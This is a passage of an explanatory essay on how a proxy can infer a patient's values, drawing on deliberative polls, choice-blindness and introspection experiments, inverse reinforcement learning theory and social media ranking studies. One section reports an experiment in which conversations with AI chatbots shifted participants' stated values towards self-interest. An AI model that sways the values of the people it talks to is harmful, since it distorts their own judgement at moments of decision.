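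Christian List and colleagues looked at a different kind of agreement in a 2013 analysis of several deliberative polls. They tested whether participants ranked policies as if along a single line, for example from the least public spending to the most, with each person preferring options nearer to their own favourite. More participants did so after deliberating, especially on issues that had received little public attention. They had moved towards agreeing on what the question was, though they could still answer it differently. Maria and her brother might also come to agree that her decision is about how much dependence is worth accepting for an extra year of life, but still name different amounts.

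These polls show that a few days of information and discussion can change many people's opinions about policies, but they are much weaker evidence about values. A Republican who dropped the immigration proposal may have learned that it was impractical while caring about border control as much as before. The participants also read the same briefings and talked to one another, so some may have changed their opinions to get along. To test whether the order of information matters, researchers would have to give similar groups the same material in different orders and compare their conclusions. Even then, a long weekend is far less reflection than Brandt or Yudkowsky had in mind.

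### More than one idealised Maria

Maria's proxy might try to imagine how she would reflect. In one version, she first spends time with people who have needed daily care for years and enjoy their lives, then hears how tired their families are. In another, she first watches an exhausted daughter nursing her mother, and never quite believes the contented patients she meets later. Both versions of Maria learn the same facts and make no errors of logic, but the first accepts the treatment and the second refuses it.

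The proxy can't use idealised-preference theories to determine which of these is the real Maria, and people have often decided that the real version of someone is the one who agrees with them. The proxy also can't rely on how she would feel later. She might adapt to being looked after and be glad that she had lived, but she might now dread becoming someone who no longer minded being looked after.

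The proxy can still look for conclusions that the different versions of her share. Probably all of them would want to avoid pain, and none would want treatment that ruined her family. They might also all accept a new option, such as paid carers in her own home, which would leave her some independence and spare her relatives the work. This is like the society that is both blissful and wise, except that the compromise is between versions of one person.

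If the versions of Maria still disagree, Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open suggests starting the treatment, provided the doctors can stop it later, because refusing it cannot be undone. This reason isn't decisive. A version of Maria who feared dependence above all might object to even a month of it, and relatives sometimes find it harder to stop a treatment than to decline it at the start.

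Yudkowsky also thought that people should be more cautious than his imagined AI system. A person helping a friend, he wrote, should not extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering in each other's lives "for their own good". Maria can't agree to anything now, but her proxy can keep to corrections that she would have accepted at once. If she expected to be ignored on the ward but the care is attentive, the proxy can correct for that. The proxy goes too far if the argument for treatment depends on Maria concluding, after years of thought, that independence never mattered much.

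## Experiments on how well people know their own values

Every method of working out what Maria would want starts from something she said or did, and her questionnaire is useful only if she knew her own values when she filled it in. Psychologists have good reasons to doubt self-reports, because people misidentify the causes of their own behaviour, defend answers they never gave, and rank the same options differently depending on the question. But most of these errors concern why people chose something, or choices between options they found hard to separate. People report considerably more accurately how much particular considerations mattered to them.

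### Mistaken explanations

In one experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reported this and many other experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, and argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments.

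People also think they were influenced by things that did not affect them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from a John Updike novel in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

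Students who had not read the description predicted that it would have almost exactly the effect that the others reported. Nisbett and Wilson take this to suggest that people explain their reactions by considering what would plausibly cause them, which an outsider can do equally well, rather than by observing their own minds. On this view, a person can still be right about why she did something, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

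Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their results to estimate how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They added that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. The errors were also about why people chose something, and a shopper who is wrong about why she picked a pair of stockings may still be right that she wants good ones.

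Maria's proxy should still be careful about using Maria's reasons to decide on the treatment. If Maria said she valued independence because she hated being a burden, she may have been wrong about the reason even if she was right about the value. Perhaps she mainly disliked being told what to do, in which case tactful carers would solve much of the problem.

### Defending a choice they never made

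*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people would notice if they were given the option they had rejected. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

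Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including people who said afterwards that they had noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. Even people who had unlimited time and saw faces that looked very different noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

Some participants justified their choice by citing a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others were apparently still describing the face they had chosen, and praised her smile when the woman they were now shown looked solemn. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones.

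Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same approach with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about current issues, such as whether governments should monitor emails to fight crime.

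The researchers had stuck a slip of paper over part of the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed new statements underneath. Two of these meant the opposite of the originals, so someone who had strongly agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor emails now appeared to strongly agree that they should be permitted to. The experimenter asked participants to read three of their answers aloud and explain them.

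| | General principles | Current issues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 81 | 79 |
| Reversals noticed at the time | 34% | 49% |
| Reversals people claimed afterwards to have noticed | 11% | 1% |
| Total | 44% | 50% |

Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing the participants' original answers, and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own opinion at least once.

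These participants had opinions on the issues. The reversals they missed moved their answers by 4.4 points on average, and they missed 31% of the reversals when their original answer was at either end of the scale. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

People's trust in the form explains this better than politeness does. Those who noticed a reversal usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale, and almost nobody suspected a trick. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* found no support for the idea that people were reluctant to contradict the experimenter, and neither did the earlier experiments it cites.

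Hall and colleagues considered whether opinions that people can reverse so easily are real opinions. They were reluctant to say no, because that would mean that about half of Swedes had no real opinion on the most prominent moral issues in their country. A person can also care about both privacy and safety and be able to argue for either. Someone who argues for safety after a reversal still cares about privacy, but may never have had a firm view about which matters more. This would be a problem for a proxy, who usually needs to know how a person ranks two things she cares about.

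Choice blindness matters most when someone else tells a person what she thinks. If Maria were awake but confused, and her brother told her that she had always said she would hate to be looked after, she might sincerely agree and explain why, even if she had never said it. Hall's participants had a better chance of noticing a mistake, since they had written their answers only minutes before. So her proxy should ask her open questions without first reminding her of her supposed views.

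### How accurately people report what they weighed

The best evidence for self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes, which differed in nine ways, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then rated how much each feature had counted in their decisions.

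The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. In the standard model, a home's overall value to someone is

*V* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉,

where each *x* describes one feature of the home and each *w* is the weight that the person gives that feature. Someone who always picks the larger home, however bad the traffic, has a large weight for size and a weight near zero for traffic. Only 40% of participants combined the features as this formula describes. Others used short cuts, such as considering only the feature they cared about most. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used the full formula, so they may have counted some people as wrong about themselves when the model was wrong about them.

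Participants' reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.80 on average, and at 0.86 when the researchers repeated the study with different pairs of homes. About half of these participants had used a single feature, which made the task easy, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. In another version, people chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, and the correlation was lower, at 0.57. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

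If people only infer their reasons from what is plausible, an observer with the same information should do as well. So Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they guessed that person's weights. The choosers still did better, though they weren't paid for accuracy. Their reports explained more of the variation in the estimated weights than the observers' guesses did, twice as much for homes and five times as much for films. However, the observers were strangers, and a close friend might have guessed better.

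These results do not contradict the stockings experiment, since people could know how much size had mattered to them and still miss the effect of which home appeared on the right. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they chose and gave them a list of the relevant features. They then asked about the weights straight after 100 similar choices, whereas few people make a choice like Maria's more than once.

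People were also worse at describing their method than their weights. About 35% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used for homes, and 47% for films, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied greatly between people, and none of the researchers' measures predicted it well, including questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had. A proxy should therefore not trust someone's account of herself more just because she seems to know herself well.

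### When the question changes the answer

Even an accurate report may describe only what mattered to someone when answering a particular kind of question. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked students to choose between two bets and later to put a price on each. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a lower chance of a large one. Across three experiments with 261 male students, those who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one.

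The researchers interviewed one student about the following pair. The table adds the average result of each bet if he played it many times.

| | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11 in 36, for 1,600 points | 35 in 36, for 400 points |
| Chance of losing | 25 in 36, for 150 points | 1 in 36, for 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
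| Times he chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

His bids imply that bet A was worth more to him, but he chose bet B every time. If he had been willing to buy and sell at these prices, someone could have sold him bet A for 550 points, let him exchange it for bet B, which he preferred, and bought bet B back for 400. He would have lost 150 points and had no bet left. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

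Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people price bets. People start with the prize and reduce it to allow for the bet's drawbacks. For bet A, the student would have started at 1,600 and not come down far enough. For bet B, he seems to have started at 400 and stayed there. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence.

This led to the idea that people construct many of their preferences while answering. If the student had already ranked the bets, both questions should have revealed the same ranking. Instead, he seems to have produced a new ranking each time, using a method that suited the question. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a follow-up study in Las Vegas, Lichtenstein and Slovic restated their view that the form of the answer fundamentally changes how people process the information.

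Making a choice may also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites several studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, although the evidence is disputed.

But the two bets were worth almost the same on average, and the student would never have preferred losing 100 points to winning 400. People have more room to construct a preference when the options are close in value. The student also answered each type of question consistently, so anyone who had asked him only one type would have been too confident about what he wanted.

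Maria's questionnaire has the same weakness. When rating how important independence is to her, she might think of it in isolation and give it the highest rating. But if she were asked whether she would accept daily help in exchange for five more years with her family, she might think mainly of her family. If the two answers conflicted, neither would automatically be her real preference, but I would give more weight to the second because it answers a question closer to the one her proxy has to answer.

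### How long people's priorities last

Maria's questionnaire may also be out of date. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) summarises earlier research which found that people's overall priorities usually change slowly, over years. This is reassuring if she answered recently, but less so if she answered at 30 and is now 70.

People seem to underestimate how much they will change. In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past decade, and others predicted how much they would change in the next one. At every age, people reported more change than others of a similar age predicted. The researchers called this the end of history illusion. It suggests that Maria could have sincerely said she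 would never accept being dependent and still have been wrong about what she would think ten years later.

Part of that gap could come from people misremembering the past. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and many changed their minds as a result. When the researchers asked what opinion they had given a week earlier, participants reported their new opinion instead of the one they had actually given. So when someone says she has always thought something, a dated record is much better evidence than her memory.

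People's priorities can also shift for a few minutes. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the values people reported, with small to medium effects. The effect of one 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others was still detectable four weeks later.

Rahman and colleagues tested whether an ordinary conversation with an AI system could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. They had 200 American adults each write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city or stay where one's partner wants to live. After each dilemma, participants rated 19 of Schwartz's portraits, one for each of his narrower values.

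Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma. 150 people discussed the second dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

The main outcome was how highly people rated values concerning their own interests (openness to change and self-enhancement) relative to values concerning their relations with others (conservation and self-transcendence). Compared with people who had only read the text, those who had talked to a model shifted towards values concerning their own interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the six-point scale. The effect sizes (*d*) were 0.37 to 0.51, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above roughly 64% to 70% of it if the scores followed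 a bell curve.

The difference had practically disappeared by the third dilemma, within a session that usually took about half an hour. Most of the effect came from higher ratings for self-enhancement. Raw ratings for concern for others changed little, and appeared to fall mainly because the researchers had subtracted each person's average rating, which had risen.

The experiment doesn't show that the models' own values caused the shift. The conversations took about four minutes longer than reading, so the extra thinking may have been responsible. All the participants were American, and they were advising strangers, not making decisions about their own lives. But even a short-lived shift could matter if it happened while someone was making an irreversible choice. Such shifts are also a problem for AI systems that interview people about their values, because the conversation may influence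 the answers. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring people's values before the conversation, independently of it, or again after a delay.

### Which claims about oneself to trust

People's reports of their own values seem to mean something, because they partly match how people behave. In a 2003 study, Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with how often they acted on them, as reported by themselves or by their partners and peers. The match was strong for tradition and stimulation, moderate for self-direction, and weak for benevolence, conformity, security and achievement. Bardi and Schwartz thought social pressure might explain the weak matches. For example, most people help their relatives because others expect it, whether or not they put benevolence first.

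A self-report is more reliable when the person has said much the same thing on separate occasions and in answer to different kinds of question. It is also more reliable when it concerns how much a familiar consideration matters to her, especially if she has recently made real choices involving it. If Maria told her doctor, her brother and a friend over several years that she would accept a shorter life to avoid daily care, her proxy would have much better evidence than from one questionnaire.

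Her proxy should be more sceptical of her explanations for past decisions, her claims that she has always felt a certain way, and her predictions about how she would feel after years of being looked after. The proxy should also be more sceptical of her ranking of two things she cared about almost equally, particularly if she gave it only once or just after someone had tried to persuade her.

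## Inferring values from behaviour

Maria's proxy could rely less on what Maria said about herself and more on what she did. Computer scientists try something similar when they build systems that learn what people want by watching them, as do economists when they use people's purchases to estimate what would make them better off. Opposite values can produce the same behaviour, so all of them need an assumption about how people turn values into actions, and they cannot get it by watching people for longer.

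### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a system a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system instead observes what someone does and looks for the reward function that best explains it. If a driver always takes the coast road although the motorway is faster, the system might infer that she values the scenery.

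That inference depends on the planner, the process that turns a person's values into actions, errors included. If the system assumes that the driver never makes mistakes, one wrong turning will mislead it. Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. For a choice between *X* and *Y*, a common formula is

P(*X*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*αD*)),

where *D* is how much more reward *X* offers than *Y*, and *α* is how reliably the person picks the better option. When *α* is 0 she chooses at random, and as it grows she makes fewer mistakes.

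Suppose Maria put her parents ahead of an opportunity of her own in eight out of ten similar choices. The formula then gives only the product, *αD* = 1.39, and not *α* or *D* separately. Perhaps *α* is 1 and *D* is 1.39, or perhaps *α* is 10 and *D* is 0.139, in which case her preference is weaker but she chooses more carefully. Or perhaps *α* is −1 and *D* is −1.39, which would mean that she preferred the opportunities and usually picked the option she wanted less. Observing a thousand more choices would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate the two numbers. Researchers exclude the last possibility by requiring *α* to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but not one that Maria's choices can confirm.

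### One set of choices, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem extends well beyond this formula. They let the planner *p* be any rule that turns a reward function *R* into a policy, which describes what a person would do in every situation. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains Maria's behaviour if it produces her policy. The paper assumes that the observer knows her policy perfectly, so the difficulty is not a lack of data. Even then, every reward function fits her behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce her policy.

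The table applies their main examples to Maria.

| Planner | Reward | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rational (*p*) | *R* | She loves her parents and acts accordingly |
| Anti-rational (−*p*) | −*R* | She wants to get away from her parents and does the opposite of what would achieve it |
| Ignores rewards | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and follows her habits |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, for no further reason |
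| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always does what she hates most |

Some of these explanations are absurd, but the proxy has the same difficulty with ordinary ones. If Maria turned down the job because she loved being with her parents, she might accept the treatment to have more time with her family. If she turned it down to avoid feeling guilty, she might refuse the treatment, because being a burden would make her feel guilty every day. If she turned it down because she was in the habit of living nearby, her choice is little evidence of whether she would accept the treatment.

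The proxy could look for occasions when these motives would have led to different behaviour, such as when nobody would have blamed Maria for not visiting her parents. If she visited them anyway, love looks more likely than fear of reproach, though some people feel guilty without being blamed, and she would also have gone if she visited out of habit. If she stayed at home, she may still have loved them but been too tired to go. To learn from either outcome, the proxy has to assume something about how Maria's motives affected her behaviour. Asking Maria while she could still speak would not have removed the need for this assumption, since her policy includes what she would say.

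Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the point with a hand of poker. Alice has a hand that only one other can beat, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may have it. Alice stays in. She may want to win the money and think, given the odds, that Bob probably doesn't have the better hand. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have it. Either goal would lead a rational Alice to stay in, even though the two are opposites. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might be able to tell which goal she had, provided they knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob.

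A wrong guess can lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about a system that has no information about how behaviour relates to reward. Whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour.

### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A planner and a reward that fit Maria together give a description of all her behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest such description. The explanation in which Maria wants nothing consists of that description and a line or two more, which makes it close to the simplest possible.

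Simplicity also does not distinguish an explanation from its opposite. A program that models Maria as loving her parents needs only two more minus signs to model her as repeatedly trying and failing to get away from them.

The explanation that most people would call reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify where Maria goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, for example, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values and errors would include many details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation.

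There are other ways to measure simplicity. Someone could invent a programming language in which the intended explanation is a single character, but they would need to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours the explanation in which Maria wants nothing. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three strangest pairs in the table, but other unreasonable pairs would probably meet it.

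This shows only that an observer cannot infer values from behaviour and a preference for simple explanations alone. Few observers have so little to go on, so inferring values from behaviour may still be possible.

### What observers take for granted

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. For example, if a man runs onto a platform just as his train leaves, everyone assumes that he wanted to catch it, not that he wanted to miss it and only just managed to.

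The dispute about universal values therefore matters in practice. If Maria's mind works much like her proxy's, the proxy can use her own mind as a model of Maria's planner. Evolution does not directly rule out an anti-rational Maria, because selection acts on behaviour, and she would behave the same way as a rational Maria. But most people would say that a goal somebody always acts against is not really her goal, and the proxy has no reason to think Maria is an exception.

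Almost everyone is capable of both love and guilt, so a proxy can't use shared machinery to work out which of them motivated a particular person. The proxy also needs to know which motive usually keeps people near their parents, and that requires people to have something closer to shared priorities. Suppose 100 women turn down a job abroad, 90 out of love and 10 out of guilt, and they otherwise behave alike. An observer who always assumes love will seem very accurate because she is right about 90 of them, but she will be wrong about every woman who acted out of guilt, and watching those 10 for longer won't correct her.

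A shared core of values therefore makes inference possible, but by the same reasoning it should mislead observers most about unusual people. The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. Observers may not notice that a person is unusual, because they can explain the behaviour as a mistake. A sociable neighbour may think that a hermit who likes solitude is too shy to make friends. If Maria really did value independence above survival, a proxy who assumed that everyone wants to live might attribute her refusal to depression.

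Agreement between observers is not strong evidence that they are right, because they may all start from the same assumption. They also sometimes disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

### Assumptions that researchers have tried

One approach is to list some common mistakes in advance and have a system infer which of them a person is making. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who may have false beliefs and who care too much about the present. In the model, a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its full value, where a larger *k* means more impatience.

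This makes people inconsistent. Suppose *k* is 1 and each step is a day. A person values $100 now at 100 and $110 tomorrow at 55, so she takes the $100. But she values $100 in 30 days at 3.23 and $110 in 31 days at 3.44, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

Evans and colleagues imagined a woman who, walking to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Over three trips, she ends up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A system that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as a random error. Their system, which accounts for temptation, gave a probability of only 59% that she prefers the café, though this rises if the researchers assume that people make fewer random errors.

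They also asked 120 people to explain routes like these. People gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or took a longer route to avoid it. Participants had already seen her go to the café twice, which made temptation a natural explanation. The experiment suggests that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but it can't show that either are right, because the walker was invented and had no actual preferences to check.

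The model also treats impatience as a flaw in the walker's planning, not as one of the walker's values. Someone who thinks life is for enjoying now might disagree. The distinction could matter for Maria too. If she planned every year to move abroad the next, her apparent devotion to her parents may have been procrastination.

Another approach is to let people decide what counts as a mistake. This would use the agreement between observers, but the standard would vary with the judges. Armstrong and Mindermann describe research by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a problem about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer. A system that learned Maria's values from such judgments would also learn the judges' views about what is rational.

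A system can also start from a list of values that people are assumed to share. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues give their system the names of the relevant values, and it learns what each value means in a particular setting and how much weight each person gives it. A person's total reward is a weighted sum over values such as safety and speed, just as Morris and colleagues' formula for a home is a weighted sum over features such as size. As in Schwartz's surveys, people can recognise the same values but rank them differently.

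The researchers tried the method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The drivers' weights were harder to learn because the values were correlated. If the safest road is nearly always the quickest, a driver's choices barely show which she cares about more. In a simulation, researchers can compare the weights they recover with the ones they put in, but nobody can do that for Maria. The method also assumes that values mainly guide a person's behaviour, which would be wrong if she acted from habit.

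*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay from an online forum, argues that a system can learn human values only if they vary in a few basic ways. The essay uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for how many examples of someone's behaviour a system needs. With 1,000 separate features of value and decisions that play out over about 100 steps, the formula gives more than 20 billion examples. Reducing the features to ten cuts this number by a factor of about 200.

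The author had spent only a few hours on the question, and the argument overstates what the formula shows. The formula gives a number of examples that would be enough, but a system might need far fewer. Commenters also objected that a value may be complicated even if an AI system represents it compactly. A model may represent elephants with a single direction in its internal activity, but that doesn't mean someone could explain an elephant to an alien with a single number.

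The essay suggests a useful test. If values have about ten dimensions, predictions of someone's choices should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. Even a positive result would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because even if someone had only one value, her behaviour would also fit the opposite value.

### Whether there is a true preference to find

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences, and have judged policies by how well they satisfy them. Experiments such as the one in which a student bid more for one bet but chose the other every time have made that assumption hard to maintain. A common response, which critics call preference purification, is to treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and reconstruct what the person would have chosen with correct reasoning.

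Preference purification tries to infer what a person really wants by removing the effects of psychological interference from their choices. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this method relies on an implausible picture of the mind, in which each person is a rational agent trapped inside a psychology that interferes with its choices. They argue that economists have assumed this inner agent without showing that it exists.

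A woman might order cake when a waiter wheels a dessert trolley to her table, but fruit when she reads a menu. She knows how both taste and how healthy they are, and her reasoning is sound each time. She wants cake more when she can see it. An economist who tried to correct her mistakes would find none, and would still not know which dessert she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an observer can't identify the right combination of values and errors from behaviour alone. This example raises the more radical worry that there may be no right combination to identify.

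Defenders of purification say they don't need an inner agent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman criticised the argument against purification, and the reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), acknowledges that he did not fully endorse purification himself. A later article, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can use structural rationality as a standard for assessing someone's preferences without claiming that any part of that person's mind already meets it.

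This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't tell economists how to correct conflicting preferences. The student could become consistent by lowering his bid for the bet he rejected or by choosing it instead. Lichtenstein and Slovic's account of how people price bets is a reason to distrust the bids. Purification is most convincing in cases like that, where psychologists can explain how a particular error arises, and much less convincing for the woman with the dessert trolley.

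Some critics think policymakers should help people choose for themselves instead of trying to satisfy their purified preferences. That may be good advice for a government, but Maria's proxy can't follow it.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a huge scale. Their ranking systems typically predict which posts a user will like, share, reply to or linger over, and show her more of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how this could go wrong even if a company cared only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

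Their model divides the user into an impulsive system 1 and a thoughtful system 2. After each post, there is a probability *p* that system 1 carries her on to the next one whether or not she wants it. There is a probability *q* that system 2 still has something to gain from another post. A post is worth *v* on average while system 2 is interested and nothing afterwards, and each post takes time that would be worth *W* elsewhere. If she uses the platform at all, the average length of a visit and her net benefit from it are

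length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first term covers the posts she is glad to see and the second covers the posts she sees because she can't stop. The table uses *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1 for illustration.

| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.50 | 0.90 | 11 | 4 |
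| Much harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| As hard to put down as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.90 | 15 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 7 |

A company that sees a user's visits lengthen from 10 posts to 14 can't tell whether the user's benefit has risen to 7 or fallen to 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a company can only make its feed harder to put down, the feed that holds users longest leaves them with no benefit. If the company makes the feed any harder to put down than that, users who had been spending more and more time on the platform suddenly quit.

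This theoretical model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's real ones. That assumption is also normative. It may be fair when the choice is about eating crisps, but it is less obviously so for a person who plans to spend every evening on self-improvement but is happier chatting to friends.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared engagement with stated preferences on Twitter (now X). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system would have shown each user, and also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

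Overall, participants liked the ranking system's choices only slightly better than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those political tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking system made people spend more time on the platform, so what held people's attention differed somewhat from what they said they wanted.

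Stated preferences also had a drawback. When the researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had asked for, the result was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A full-scale version might turn out differently, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, and their participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

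In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used Schwartz's 19 values to examine where the mismatch comes from. They surveyed 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and used a language model to identify which of these values the posts in their feeds expressed. They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with several rankings based on the posts.

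| Ranking based on | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the ranking system promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

The posts of accounts that people followed also matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. Replies did not match them well, perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. Yet X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike and the system then shows them more such posts.

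They have not tested that explanation directly, and their data on what individuals did with posts came from only 149 people. When they repeated the study, the posts the system promoted matched Republicans' values very slightly (0.04) and still conflicted with Democrats' (−0.20). But the results suggest that a system could reach different conclusions about the same person's values depending on whether it learned from her reposts or her replies.

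Maria's proxy also has to decide which behaviour to count. If Maria once shouted at a nurse who tried to wash her, that is evidence of how she feels about dependence, and so is the month she spent deciding not to take the job abroad. It seems reasonable to give the decision more weight because she thought about it for longer, but she may have spent that month worrying about what her parents would say, and the shouting may have come from something she had never managed to admit.

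## How well relatives and statistics predict a patient's wishes

Researchers test proxies on behalf of patients who can still answer, because a proxy's judgment can't be checked with a patient who no longer can. They separately describe the same illnesses and treatments to a patient and a relative. The patient says what she would want, the relative predicts her answer, and the proportion of matches is the relative's accuracy. Relatives are right more often than not, but usually no more often than a simple rule based on what most patients want.

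### How accurate relatives are

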